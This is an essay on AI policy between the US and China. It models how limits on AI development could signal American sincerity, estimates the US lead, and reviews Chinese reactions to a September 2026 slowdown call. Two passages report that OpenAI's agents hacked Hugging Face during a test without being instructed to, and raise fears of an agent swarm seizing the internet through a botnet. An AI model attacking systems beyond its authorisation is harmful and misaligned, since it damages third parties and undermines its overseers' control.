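In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage asks how a developer or government could show outsiders that its AI work does not endanger them. He wants more research on verification, trial inspections, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. But he deliberately leaves out the economic harm a country suffers when a rival uses AI to outcompete it. For a Chinese official who suspects the US of trying to contain China,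 that may be most of the harm, so a signal meant to address that suspicion has to involve the US lead in AI.

### A model with two kinds of government

A small model shows why. Suppose the American government is one of two types. The sincere type fears AI and would accept China as an equal. The containment-seeking type wants above all to stay ahead. Either type gains if China believes it is sincere, because China might then slow its own developers or drop its countermeasures. Say the gain is worth 6 to the sincere type, which wants the slowdown for its own sake, and 4 to the containment-seeking type. All the numbers in the model are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

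| | Sincere type | Containment-seeking type |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if China believes it | 6 | 4 |
| Cost of a slowdown that keeps the lead | 1 | 1 |
| Net result if the slowdown persuades China | 5 | 3 |
| Cost of a limit that lets China catch up | 3 | 8 |
| Net result if the limit persuades China | 3 | −4 |

A government that does nothing gets 0. If a slowdown that kept the lead were enough to persuade China, both types of government would choose it, since their payoffs of 5 and 3 are both greater than 0. Chinese analysts can work this out too, so they would learn nothing from the slowdown about which type they face. The pacing that Amodei proposed has this weakness because it keeps chip controls and the American lead in place.

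By contrast, the limit that lets China catch up would make the sincere type lose 3, mostly in revenue and growth, but leave it better off overall if China is persuaded. The containment-seeking type would lose 8, twice what China's trust is worth to it. Only the sincere type would accept this limit, so China can believe that a government that accepts it is sincere.

The size of the sacrifice matters less than whether it would hurt the insincere type more than the sincere type. In this example, the United States could also prove its sincerity by burning 5 units' worth of money, because the sincere type would still come out ahead by 1 and the insincere, containment-seeking type would lose 1. But that works only because the sincere type gains more from being believed. If the sincere type gained 4 and the insincere type 6, burning enough money to deter the insincere type would deter the sincere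 type too. The limit would still distinguish them, because it sets the sincere type back 3 and the insincere type 8, leaving net results of 1 and −2.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) reaches a similar result for mistrustful states in general. It finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Offensive realists, who think states must always assume the worst about each other, deny that this helps much. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found that signals moved people in the directions it predicts. That is encouraging, though a laboratory subject who trusts the wrong person loses much less than a government does.

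### How far a limit should move Chinese opinion

Real politics would not separate the two types as perfectly as the model does. A president who wants to contain China might sign a strict limit because voters demanded it after an accident, or because his advisers had underestimated how fast China would catch up. So a Chinese analyst would have to ask how often an insincere government would adopt such a limit anyway.

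Imagine 100 American governments, of which 20 are sincere. If every sincere government adopts a limit and all 80 insincere ones imitate it, then 20 of the 100 governments with limits are sincere. The analyst began by thinking there was a 20% chance of sincerity and still thinks so. If only a quarter of the insincere governments imitate, there are 40 governments with limits, and half of them are sincere. Belief rises from 20% to 50%. In general, if a share *q* of insincere governments imitate, then by Bayes' rule

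chance of sincerity, given a limit = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*)

For belief to reach 80%, *q* would have to fall to about 6%, so the limit would have to be one that hardly any government seeking containment would adopt.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. A scholar who saw only a 5% chance that the US was sincere would raise it to about 17% after seeing a limit that a quarter of insincere governments would also adopt. He could rationally find the limit interesting and go on believing that the US aims to contain China.

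The same arithmetic applies when no limit appears. Sincere governments often fail to pass the limits they want. Suppose Congress blocks half of the sincere governments, and a quarter of insincere governments still adopt a limit. Then 10 sincere and 60 insincere governments have none, and the chance of sincerity falls only from 20% to 14%. The lack of any federal cap on American developers in 2026 is therefore fairly weak evidence of bad faith, because Congress might have failed to pass one under a sincere president too.

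### When the limit is good for business

A Chinese analyst might suspect a third motive, that the companies wanted the limit for commercial reasons unrelated to fear of AI or to China. Large developers can afford compliance departments that would bankrupt a start-up, so a licensing law might protect them from competition. A pause would let them keep selling existing models without paying for the next training run. A developer that had fallen behind might welcome a freeze on its rivals. CSET cautions that companies' interests may differ from those of their home country, and that companies may see the costs of a signal differently.

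Suppose that of the 100 governments 20 are sincere, 40 seek containment, and 40 mainly do what their largest companies ask. The companies ask for a testing law. All the sincere governments pass it, as do all the business-minded ones and a quarter of those that seek containment. That makes 70 governments with the law:

| Motive | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 20% | 29% |
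| Containment | 40% | 14% |
| Business | 40% | 57% |

The law raises the analyst's belief in American sincerity to only 29%, compared with 50% if there were no commercial explanation for it. He has good reason to doubt that containment was the motive, but the commercial explanation gives him little reason to think that Americans fear AI or would keep the law once it stopped being profitable.

How damaging this is depends on the limit. The commercial explanation fits testing and licensing rules well, since a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford to comply. It is much less convincing for a limit that lets Chinese developers catch up, because the American companies would lose customers to them. An analyst could also check who lobbied for the law. If the leading developers opposed it until it passed, the analyst could largely rule out that they had sought it for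 their own benefit.

Governments and companies can send a powerful signal by acting together, as CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* says. But when companies publicly support a law that binds them, they also make it easier to suspect that the law suits them.

To show what the American government wants, limits on AI developers should hurt the government itself. An administration that dislikes technology companies could cost them billions without giving up anything it values. Lost tax revenue and angry donors would hurt it more, and weakening its own armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably hurt it most.

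### When the prize is overwhelming power

In the model so far, the lead is worth a fixed 8 to a government that seeks containment, but the most advanced AI might be worth incomparably more. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the possibility that the first country to build AI that outperforms people at most mental work would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way indefinitely in every area that matters. They are not sure that this is possible, but they worry that a rival who believed it might start a war to prevent it. They therefore ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to use such power to destroy another country's independence.

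They see two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that China would have to judge how the United States will behave after its position has changed completely. A country may stop behaving well once others can no longer punish it. Penalties that look large today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

Patell and Guest call the second obstacle the type-shift problem. Signaling models usually assume that a government's intentions stay the same, but presidents leave office and people change their minds, perhaps especially when they are about to become all-powerful. Suppose China would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from American domination (again, illustrative numbers). By Patell and Guest's reasoning, China should refrain from war only if the chance that a restrained America turns aggressive is at most 10/100, or 10%. Two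 elections that each had a 6% chance of producing an aggressive government would exceed that limit, because the combined chance is about 12%.

Patell and Guest think sunk costs are nearly useless here. They model a game in which China attacks unless the United States pays some amount to show restraint. Suppose war costs the United States 10, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay at most 10, because beyond that it would prefer war. The aggressive government would pay up to 110, because paying lets it avoid a war that costs 10 and take a prize worth 100. The aggressive government would therefore pay any amount the restrained one would. If *c* is the cost of war, *V* the value of the prize and *m* the payment, the signal needs both *m* ≤ *c*, so that the restrained government pays, and *m* ≥ *c* +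 *V*, so that the aggressive one doesn't. This is impossible whenever the prize is worth anything.

Sunk costs, such as burning money, don't show good faith when the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from seeming harmless. Installment costs, which are spread over time, fail for the same reason, since an aggressive government would keep bearing them until it no longer needed to pretend.

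Tying hands could work in principle. If the penalty for breaking the promise were greater than 100, even an aggressive government would keep it. China would then be safe, though it would still know nothing about American motives. But a penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States had gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

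Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could, for example, house a large number of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States then attacked someone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They admit that nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and that a newly dominant America might take them back by force.

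They also think they have described the hardest case. A real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, and whether the United States would get one or abuse it. Such a rival might need only modest reassurance, and only until it caught up or the balance of power shifted in some other way.

### From using AI to building it

All of this concerns a promise not to misuse powerful AI after building it. Patell and Guest don't discuss the option of not building it, which is what the strictest proposed limits amount to. The closest option they discuss is a guarantee that American AI will lack the abilities that could bring a decisive advantage, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. They doubt that this is practical, partly because such abilities tend to appear as models become more capable in general, so developers would have to keep removing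 them. A compute cap avoids that difficulty by slowing general progress, but it also slows the development of useful abilities.

The argument against sunk costs as signals does not fully apply to a limit that lets China catch up. Burning money costs both types of government the same amount and leaves the prize unchanged. Such a limit takes away much of the prize, which only the aggressive government wanted. The more valuable the prize, the more that government gives up by accepting the limit.

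Whether China learns anything from the limit then depends on what China would do without one. Suppose the United States would have a 60% chance of winning the prize without the limit and a 10% chance with it, and that an aggressive American government values the prize at 100. If China's only alternative is to go on competing peacefully, that government can expect 60 from refusing the limit and 10 from accepting it, so it would refuse unless China's trust were worth more than 50 to it. A sincere government would lose only money and growth by accepting. An American government that accepts the limit is then probably sincere, as in the two-type model.

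Now suppose that China will attack unless the United States accepts the limit. An aggressive government that refuses gets a war and loses 10. If it accepts, it keeps a 10% chance of a prize worth 100 and loses perhaps 5 to the limit's ordinary burdens, for an expected gain of 5, so it accepts. A sincere government also accepts, because it would rather lose 5 than 10. Because both would accept, China still thinks the chance of American sincerity is only 20%. But the limit reduces the chance that an aggressive America comes to dominate China from 48% (80% of 60%) to 8% (80% of 10%). That is below the 10% at which war would be worthwhile, so China no longer has a reason to attack.

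The meetings of November 2026 suggest that peaceful competition better describes the present, so China could still learn something about American motives from a US limit. But as the second case shows, a limit can make Chinese leaders safer even if they aren't convinced of anyone's good faith.

The power-shift problem largely goes away while a limit holds, because the United States has not yet outgrown its rivals. Lost trade and angry allies would still hurt it, so its promise to keep the limit is somewhat credible. The problem returns if American developers could quickly pull ahead once they abandoned the limit. Under a cap on training, they would keep their chips, their engineers and any better algorithms found in the meantime, and a government that planned to cheat would want to stockpile all three. China would also have to rule out a secret American project.

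The type-shift problem applies here almost unchanged. A sincere president and Congress could pass a limit in 2027, and their successors could repeal it in 2029. China would have been right about the leaders who passed the limit, but they would no longer be in office. Repeal would not, however, reverse the catching up that had already happened. If Chinese developers had drawn level by then, a hostile American government would have to build a new lead from nothing against a better-equipped competitor. A limit that eliminated most of the US lead in its first two years would therefore reassure China more than one that eliminated the same amount over ten, even if both laws were equally easy to repeal.

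## What would a limit cost the United States?

A limit would cost American developers money, but most American officials are more worried that it would shrink the country's lead over China. To measure the lead, researchers pick a test, find the date when an American model first reached a certain score, and count the months until a Chinese model matched it. If an American model first scored 60 in January and a Chinese model first did so in August, the lead on that test would be seven months.

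Epoch AI has also found an average US lead of seven months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Epoch compares the dates on which models became public. This probably understates the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to account for this.

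Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in his November essay that American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In May, Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) had put the lead at several months or more and noted that such estimates are uncertain. Anthropic's estimates may lean low because it wants tighter chip controls, which seem more urgent if the lead is short. Trump, who wants no slowdown, claims a lead of at least a year.

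Other estimates are based on computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports IFP's calculation that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead.

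Test scores suggest an American lead of seven to nine months, while estimates based on chips suggest a year or more. Both could be right, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. The chip estimates show roughly how far behind they would be if they couldn't.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the US lead over China has shrunk during three years of chip controls and that the best Chinese models are now at or near the frontier. They point out that Chinese models with public weights account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. But customers often pick a cheaper model that is good enough, so this is better evidence about price than about capability.

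The American lead also varies by skill. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models come closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. This skill matters more than most because AI research consists largely of writing software. The average across skills could therefore overstate the American lead in the one that would most speed up further progress.

### From months of delay to months of lead

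If American developers lose a month, the lead shrinks by a month only if Chinese developers carry on as before. Call *s* the share of an American delay that Chinese developers suffer too. Then

lead lost = months of delay × (1 − *s*)

If every American frontier developer stopped for six weeks (about 1.4 months) and *s* were 0, the delay would use up 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a twelve-month lead. If *s* were 0.5, the same delay would use up half as much.

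In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei imagined that the United States was two years ahead and could use six months of that lead, or a quarter of it, to make its own systems safe. A quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead would be 1.5 to 3 months. An industry-wide delay of six weeks would be no longer than that, even if it did not slow China at all.

Amodei has since hoped for much more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead. Under the formula, a one-year delay with *s* at 0.5 would shorten the lead by six months, which is all of it by his lower figure and half of it by his higher one. Keeping half of a twelve-month lead through a two-year delay would require an *s*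 of at least 0.75.

Amodei's answer is to hold Chinese developers back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip controls, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorized distillation. These measures could lengthen the US lead before a limit shortens it.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Nobody has measured *s*. *America First*, published in the newsletter mtslive, argues that if Chinese developers mostly copy American advances, the United States could slow AI progress everywhere without a treaty. If they do mostly copy, *s* would be close to 1. The author calls the argument speculation and wishes someone would measure how much of each foreign model derives from what American models can already do.

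ChinaTalk's analyst calls the benefit of following a leader closely "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind. Chinese developers can draft through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. They can also read about American techniques, hire away American laboratories' staff, steal ideas, and buy training data for much less a few months after those laboratories paid full price for it.

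IFP estimates that distillation alone cuts about 6.5 months from the 13-month lag Chinese developers would otherwise have. It based this partly on experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. The evidence is scarce, and ChinaTalk's analyst suspects that all the forms of drafting behind US developers together save somewhat more time.

Even if the estimate is correct, it does not determine *s*. Suppose drafting always recovers half the distance, and American developers stop for four months. The distance due to chips would shrink from 13 months to 9, so Chinese developers would be 4.5 months behind instead of 6.5. The four-month stop would reduce the US lead by two months, so *s* would be 0.5.

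Suppose instead that drafting is worth 6.5 months however close the Chinese developers are. They would end up only 2.5 months behind, the United States would lose all four months, and *s* would be 0. This assumption can't hold for a long delay, because it would imply that Chinese developers could eventually overtake American models by copying them. A value of around 0.5 is therefore reasonable for a long delay, though it could easily be much too high or too low.

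Any slowdown in China would probably come late, because Chinese developers would still have several months of existing American work to absorb. A short delay might not affect them until the next American model came out later than they expected.

American developers are also trying to stop distillation. They now hide most of a model's reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting its outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers obtain by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But a coding model's actions have to stay visible to the customer whose files it edits, and Chinese developers can train on those actions. Coding seems to be their main target. Of the 16 million suspicious exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from one campaign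 by the Chinese company MiniMax that focused on agentic coding.

Ending distillation would lengthen the American lead, but each month of delay would then use up more of it. If Chinese developers learned nothing from American models, they would be 13 months behind and *s* would be 0. With distillation, they are 6.5 months behind and *s* is 0.5, assuming distillation always closes half the gap. In both cases, an American stop would use up the lead in 13 months.

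Chip shortages probably raise *s*, because finding new training methods takes many experiments, which need chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If American developers stopped finding better methods, Chinese developers would struggle to run enough experiments to find them on their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser would expect a lower *s*, since they think the export controls have pushed China to build cheaper and more independent technology. ChinaTalk's analyst agrees that Chinese developers have made important discoveries, especially in efficiency, but thinks American developers have made far more.

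Delaying the release of models would have a different effect from delaying their development. Suppose American developers kept working at full speed but held each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then have to learn from models six months behind the true frontier. If they still closed half the gap between where their chips alone would put them and those models, they would end up 9.5 months behind the frontier instead of 6.5, so the American lead would grow by three months. To customers, though, China would seem to be catching up, because its best models would be only 3.5 months behind the best American models on sale.

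ChinaTalk's analyst reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers, arguing that release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. Such a rule could well make Americans safer, but a Chinese analyst who did the same calculations would be unlikely to consider it a sacrifice.

### What each kind of limit would cost

Testing is the cheapest limit. Alexander looked at the two state laws discussed most in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He estimated that comparable tests cost the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively, and allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1% at most.

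People at AI laboratories told Alexander that the cost would be about ten times higher, or 1% of the training cost, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He added another 1% for the outside audits and chip tracking that campaigners might ask for next. A developer that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one 9.8 times larger. If a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of one to two years, as he thinks, the lead would shrink by three to six days.

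Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the laws he had in mind, but he treats delay as a small budget item, whereas by late 2026 companies were holding models back for weeks. He also considers a case with ten such rules, each costing ten times his estimate. Together they would double the cost of training, which by his conversion would set American developers back four to seven months.

A waiting period sets research back by less than its length because researchers can keep using the previous model. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If AI doubles the pace of research and the previous model provides 80% of that speedup, a 90-day wait would set research back about nine days.

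But a developer has to wait again after every new model. With three models a year, losing nine days to each wait would add up to 27 days a year. If going back to the old model halved the pace, each wait would lose 45 days, or 135 days a year (4.4 months). Chinese developers might not share much of that delay. If a US company released its new model during the wait, Chinese developers could begin learning from it while the company's own researchers still had to build the next model with the old one.

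The effect of compute caps is harder to estimate, partly because compute has diminishing returns. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, so each doubling adds about 3.3 months. American developers would therefore lose about 3.3 months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, and 6.5 months if they gave up three quarters. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks limits on compute or on automated research would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

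An open-ended cap would shrink the American lead further as Chinese developers obtained more chips. If a cap held American developers at their present level while Chinese compute doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years. A very low cap, such as the one in MIRI's draft, would eliminate it immediately, and China would soon be far ahead if it hadn't signed the agreement.

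The table below puts the limits on the same scale. It assumes that all American developers obey and that Chinese developers do not face the same rule.

| Limit | Lead lost if *s* = 0 | Lead lost if *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and audits that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | 2 to 3 days |
| A single six-week delay | 1.4 months | 0.7 months |
| A 90-day wait after each of three models a year, if the old model halves the pace | 4.4 months a year | 2.2 months a year |
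| Halving the compute for frontier training | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |
| A one-year pause | 12 months | 6 months |
| A compute cap at the present level, if Chinese compute doubles yearly | 3.3 months a year | 1.6 months a year |

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is more optimistic than the table. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and considers it more important than a few months of research. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. The United States would still have those chips if it limited training.

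Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If five American companies divided the country's chips equally and China gave all of its chips to one project, the American advantage would fall from 9:1 to less than 2:1. He also considers that export controls might fail while American developers are slowing down. Either would make a long limit considerably more damaging to the United States than it looked when Congress passed it.

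### What the companies' own delays cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed themselves down in 2026. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If the whole US industry had stopped for those two weeks and China had not slowed, the pause would have used up 4% to 8% of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

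Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Freedom Bunker reports that releases will resume when the company is better at spotting misuse.

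Small-scale research continued. Mynavi News reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models, and that more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic also began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and its staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

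The companies have said little about what this cost. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and he called six weeks very substantial in so close a race. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figures there. In August the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, as Kahn reported, which is about $7.5 billion every six weeks. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it presumably lost much less. Its shares rose about 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently did not think the delay was ruinous.

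Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last one came first in an independent ranking of coding agents. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would have used up almost half of that lead.

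The same delay may have had almost no effect on the United States' lead, which depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. Google's engineers kept working when Anthropic's stopped. If a law made every American developer wait six weeks, their positions relative to each other would stay the same, but the country could lose ground to China. The delays of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of how much a binding limit would reduce the national lead, though they show that a frontier developer can postpone a training run without collapsing.

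Part of the time went into work that protects the lead. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the lead would disappear at once. Suppose the lead is nine months and a six-week delay across the industry shortens it by 1.4 months. On average, the delay saves more of the lead than it loses if the extra security reduces the chance of such a theft by more than about 15 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks' work. But if *s* were 0.5, halving the loss, a reduction of about 8 points would be enough, and companies would get the safety benefits as well.

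### The case against slowing down

Trump has opposed a slowdown mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said in September (quoted in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) thought the president's instincts were right. Bessent has argued that American laboratories are the country's "shield" against dangerous foreign AI, which also implies that they should not slow down.

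People who favor limits often accept much of this. In his 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. He wanted export controls to give the United States time to spare. The disagreement is mostly about how much time a limit would use and how much the country has.

On those questions, the opponents' case against modest limits is weak. Testing rules that add a few days' delay cannot decide the race. Zvi thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it did catch up. Bessent's shield would also survive a short delay. A lead protects Americans by giving them time to fix weaknesses before a rival's models can exploit them. According to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of the Firefox browser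 fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A nine-month lead would give defenders about nine months for such work, and a six-week delay with *s* at 0.5 would reduce that to a little over eight.

Alexander's sharper reply is that many people who warn that safety rules will help China also want to sell it chips. He cites an IFP calculation that selling China one of the best-value Nvidia chips would cut the American advantage in compute from 10–30x to about 2x. At 3.3 months per doubling, a drop from 10x to 2x would shorten the American lead by more than seven months. Opponents could answer that chip sales earn money and keep China dependent on American suppliers. Alexander doubts the second point because China has long wanted to make its own chips and would keep trying. In any case, someone who would risk seven months of the lead to sell chips can't consistently object to losing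 a few days of it for safety.

Opponents also say that China would not regulate its own industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that it already does. Any company that offers an AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a government security assessment and register its model, and companies had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. They also note that the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chip, although it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. A government that put building the most capable AI above all else would have wanted its laboratories to have the H200.

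This reply rebuts the claim that regulation and fast progress can't coexist. It is less useful for judging a limit on frontier training, because the Chinese assessment is tied to a product's public release, and a Chinese company could comply with every rule and still train the most powerful model in the world. The H200 purchases also don't show that the government would accept being behind for long, since it may have been protecting Huawei from competition so that China could move faster later.

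It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy opponents of a limit. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people told her the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could slow down. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing to China is more psychological than technical. If no lead is ever large enough to allow slowing down, the argument rules out every limit, and measuring the lead more accurately won't change anyone's mind.

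The United States could also lose the race in a way the formula leaves out, if China gains more from using AI widely than the United States gains from having slightly better models. Alexander says China's actual strategy is to stay a year or two behind on models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than Americans do. Graylin and Rosenwasser likewise expect the winner to be whichever country spreads AI most widely and safely through its industry. Even Anthropic, which considers model intelligence most important, says faster adoption could make up for China's less intelligent models.

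If they are right, a limit on frontier training would matter less than its opponents fear, because hospitals and factories could keep adopting the models they already have. Developers could even serve more customers with the chips that a cap freed from training. But China's gains from adoption would also continue whether or not the frontier slowed, so a high *s* would not protect the United States from them. Rules that discouraged ordinary businesses from using AI would do more damage than a limit on frontier training.

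An episode in June shows how damaging it can be to interfere with models already in use. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new model the next day and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. The government reversed the order, but Graylin and Rosenwasser think the loss of trust among foreign customers will be hard to repair. A compute cap or a waiting period, by contrast, would not take away a service customers already depend on.

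The opponents' case is strongest against long limits, especially if recursive self-improvement is close. The formula treats every month of lead as equally valuable, but the last few weeks might matter more than all the months before them if the first developer to automate AI research could then pull away from everyone else. Officials would also have to decide how long to slow down without knowing whether the lead was six months or thirteen, though a six-week delay would leave the United States ahead under any of these estimates. A one-year pause that did not slow China at all would erase any lead within Amodei's range, and the government might not discover its mistake until a Chinese developer was ahead.

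## How did China respond to the American slowdown calls of September 2026?

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow down. The Chinese replies are the closest thing so far to a test of whether American self-restraint would look sincere in China. It was hard for this proposal to look sincere, because no law backed it and Amodei called for tighter restrictions on China in the same essay.

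### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. AI had begun to help build its successors, which had sped up progress since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face though nobody had told them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up.

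He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

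In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that how far the democracies could slow down would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", because Chinese developers who had not slowed down would otherwise pull ahead. So he wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". He asked the government to keep withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asked it to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He wanted action against distillation and model theft too. If the government did all this well, he thought, it would "widen America's lead significantly" within three to five years, as Global Times quotes him.

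This plan is coherent for an American who fears both AI and China. Suppose the American lead is nine months, the restrictions add six, and the slowdown then subtracts six. American developers get six extra months for safety work and are still nine months ahead. A Chinese official would notice that the United States had kept its lead through the slowdown by holding back Chinese developers.

Amodei also wrote that pacing the whole world would "require cooperation with China". Anthropic's May policy paper explains how he could want both. In its more hopeful scenario for 2028, the United States defends its advantage in compute and democracies set the rules for AI. Anthropic thought talks with China on safety were most likely to succeed in that world, which implies that the United States should secure its lead before negotiating.

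### Who supported him

Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the call for pacing over the same weekend. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also committed OpenAI to admitting embedded evaluators. The Indian Express quotes him as saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." This statement endorses the slowdown but not the measures against China.

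President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. On Sunday, September 13, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that on Monday he called the push for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

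From Beijing's perspective, the US government had rejected the half of Amodei's plan that would burden American companies, while the half aimed at China, export controls, was already in force. In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, which Amodei had also asked for.

### Which statements were replies

News reports from that week mix answers to Amodei with Chinese statements on related subjects.

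| Date in September | Speaker | Was it a reply to the essay? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Commerce ministry | No; it answered American accusations of distillation |
| 12 (13 in one report) | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Probably not |
| 13 | Global Times editorial, and three experts in a separate article | Yes |
| 13 | Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek | Not directly, though he attacked Anthropic |
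| 14 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry spokesman | Yes |
| 14 | China Daily editorial | Yes |
| 14 | The national standards body, in a new AI safety framework | No |
| 16 | Ma Jihua, Li Yong and Zhou Mi, in Global Times | Yes, and to American opponents of a slowdown |

The FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal practice in the industry and that the accusation was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Global Times dates this reply to the Wednesday before Amodei's essay came out, but Stan, citing Global Times, presents the ministry's words as a response to the essay.

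Alberto similarly misattributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, when it comes from the Global Times editorial. Correcting these two errors leaves only a spokesman's brief answer at a press conference as the government's own reply to Amodei.

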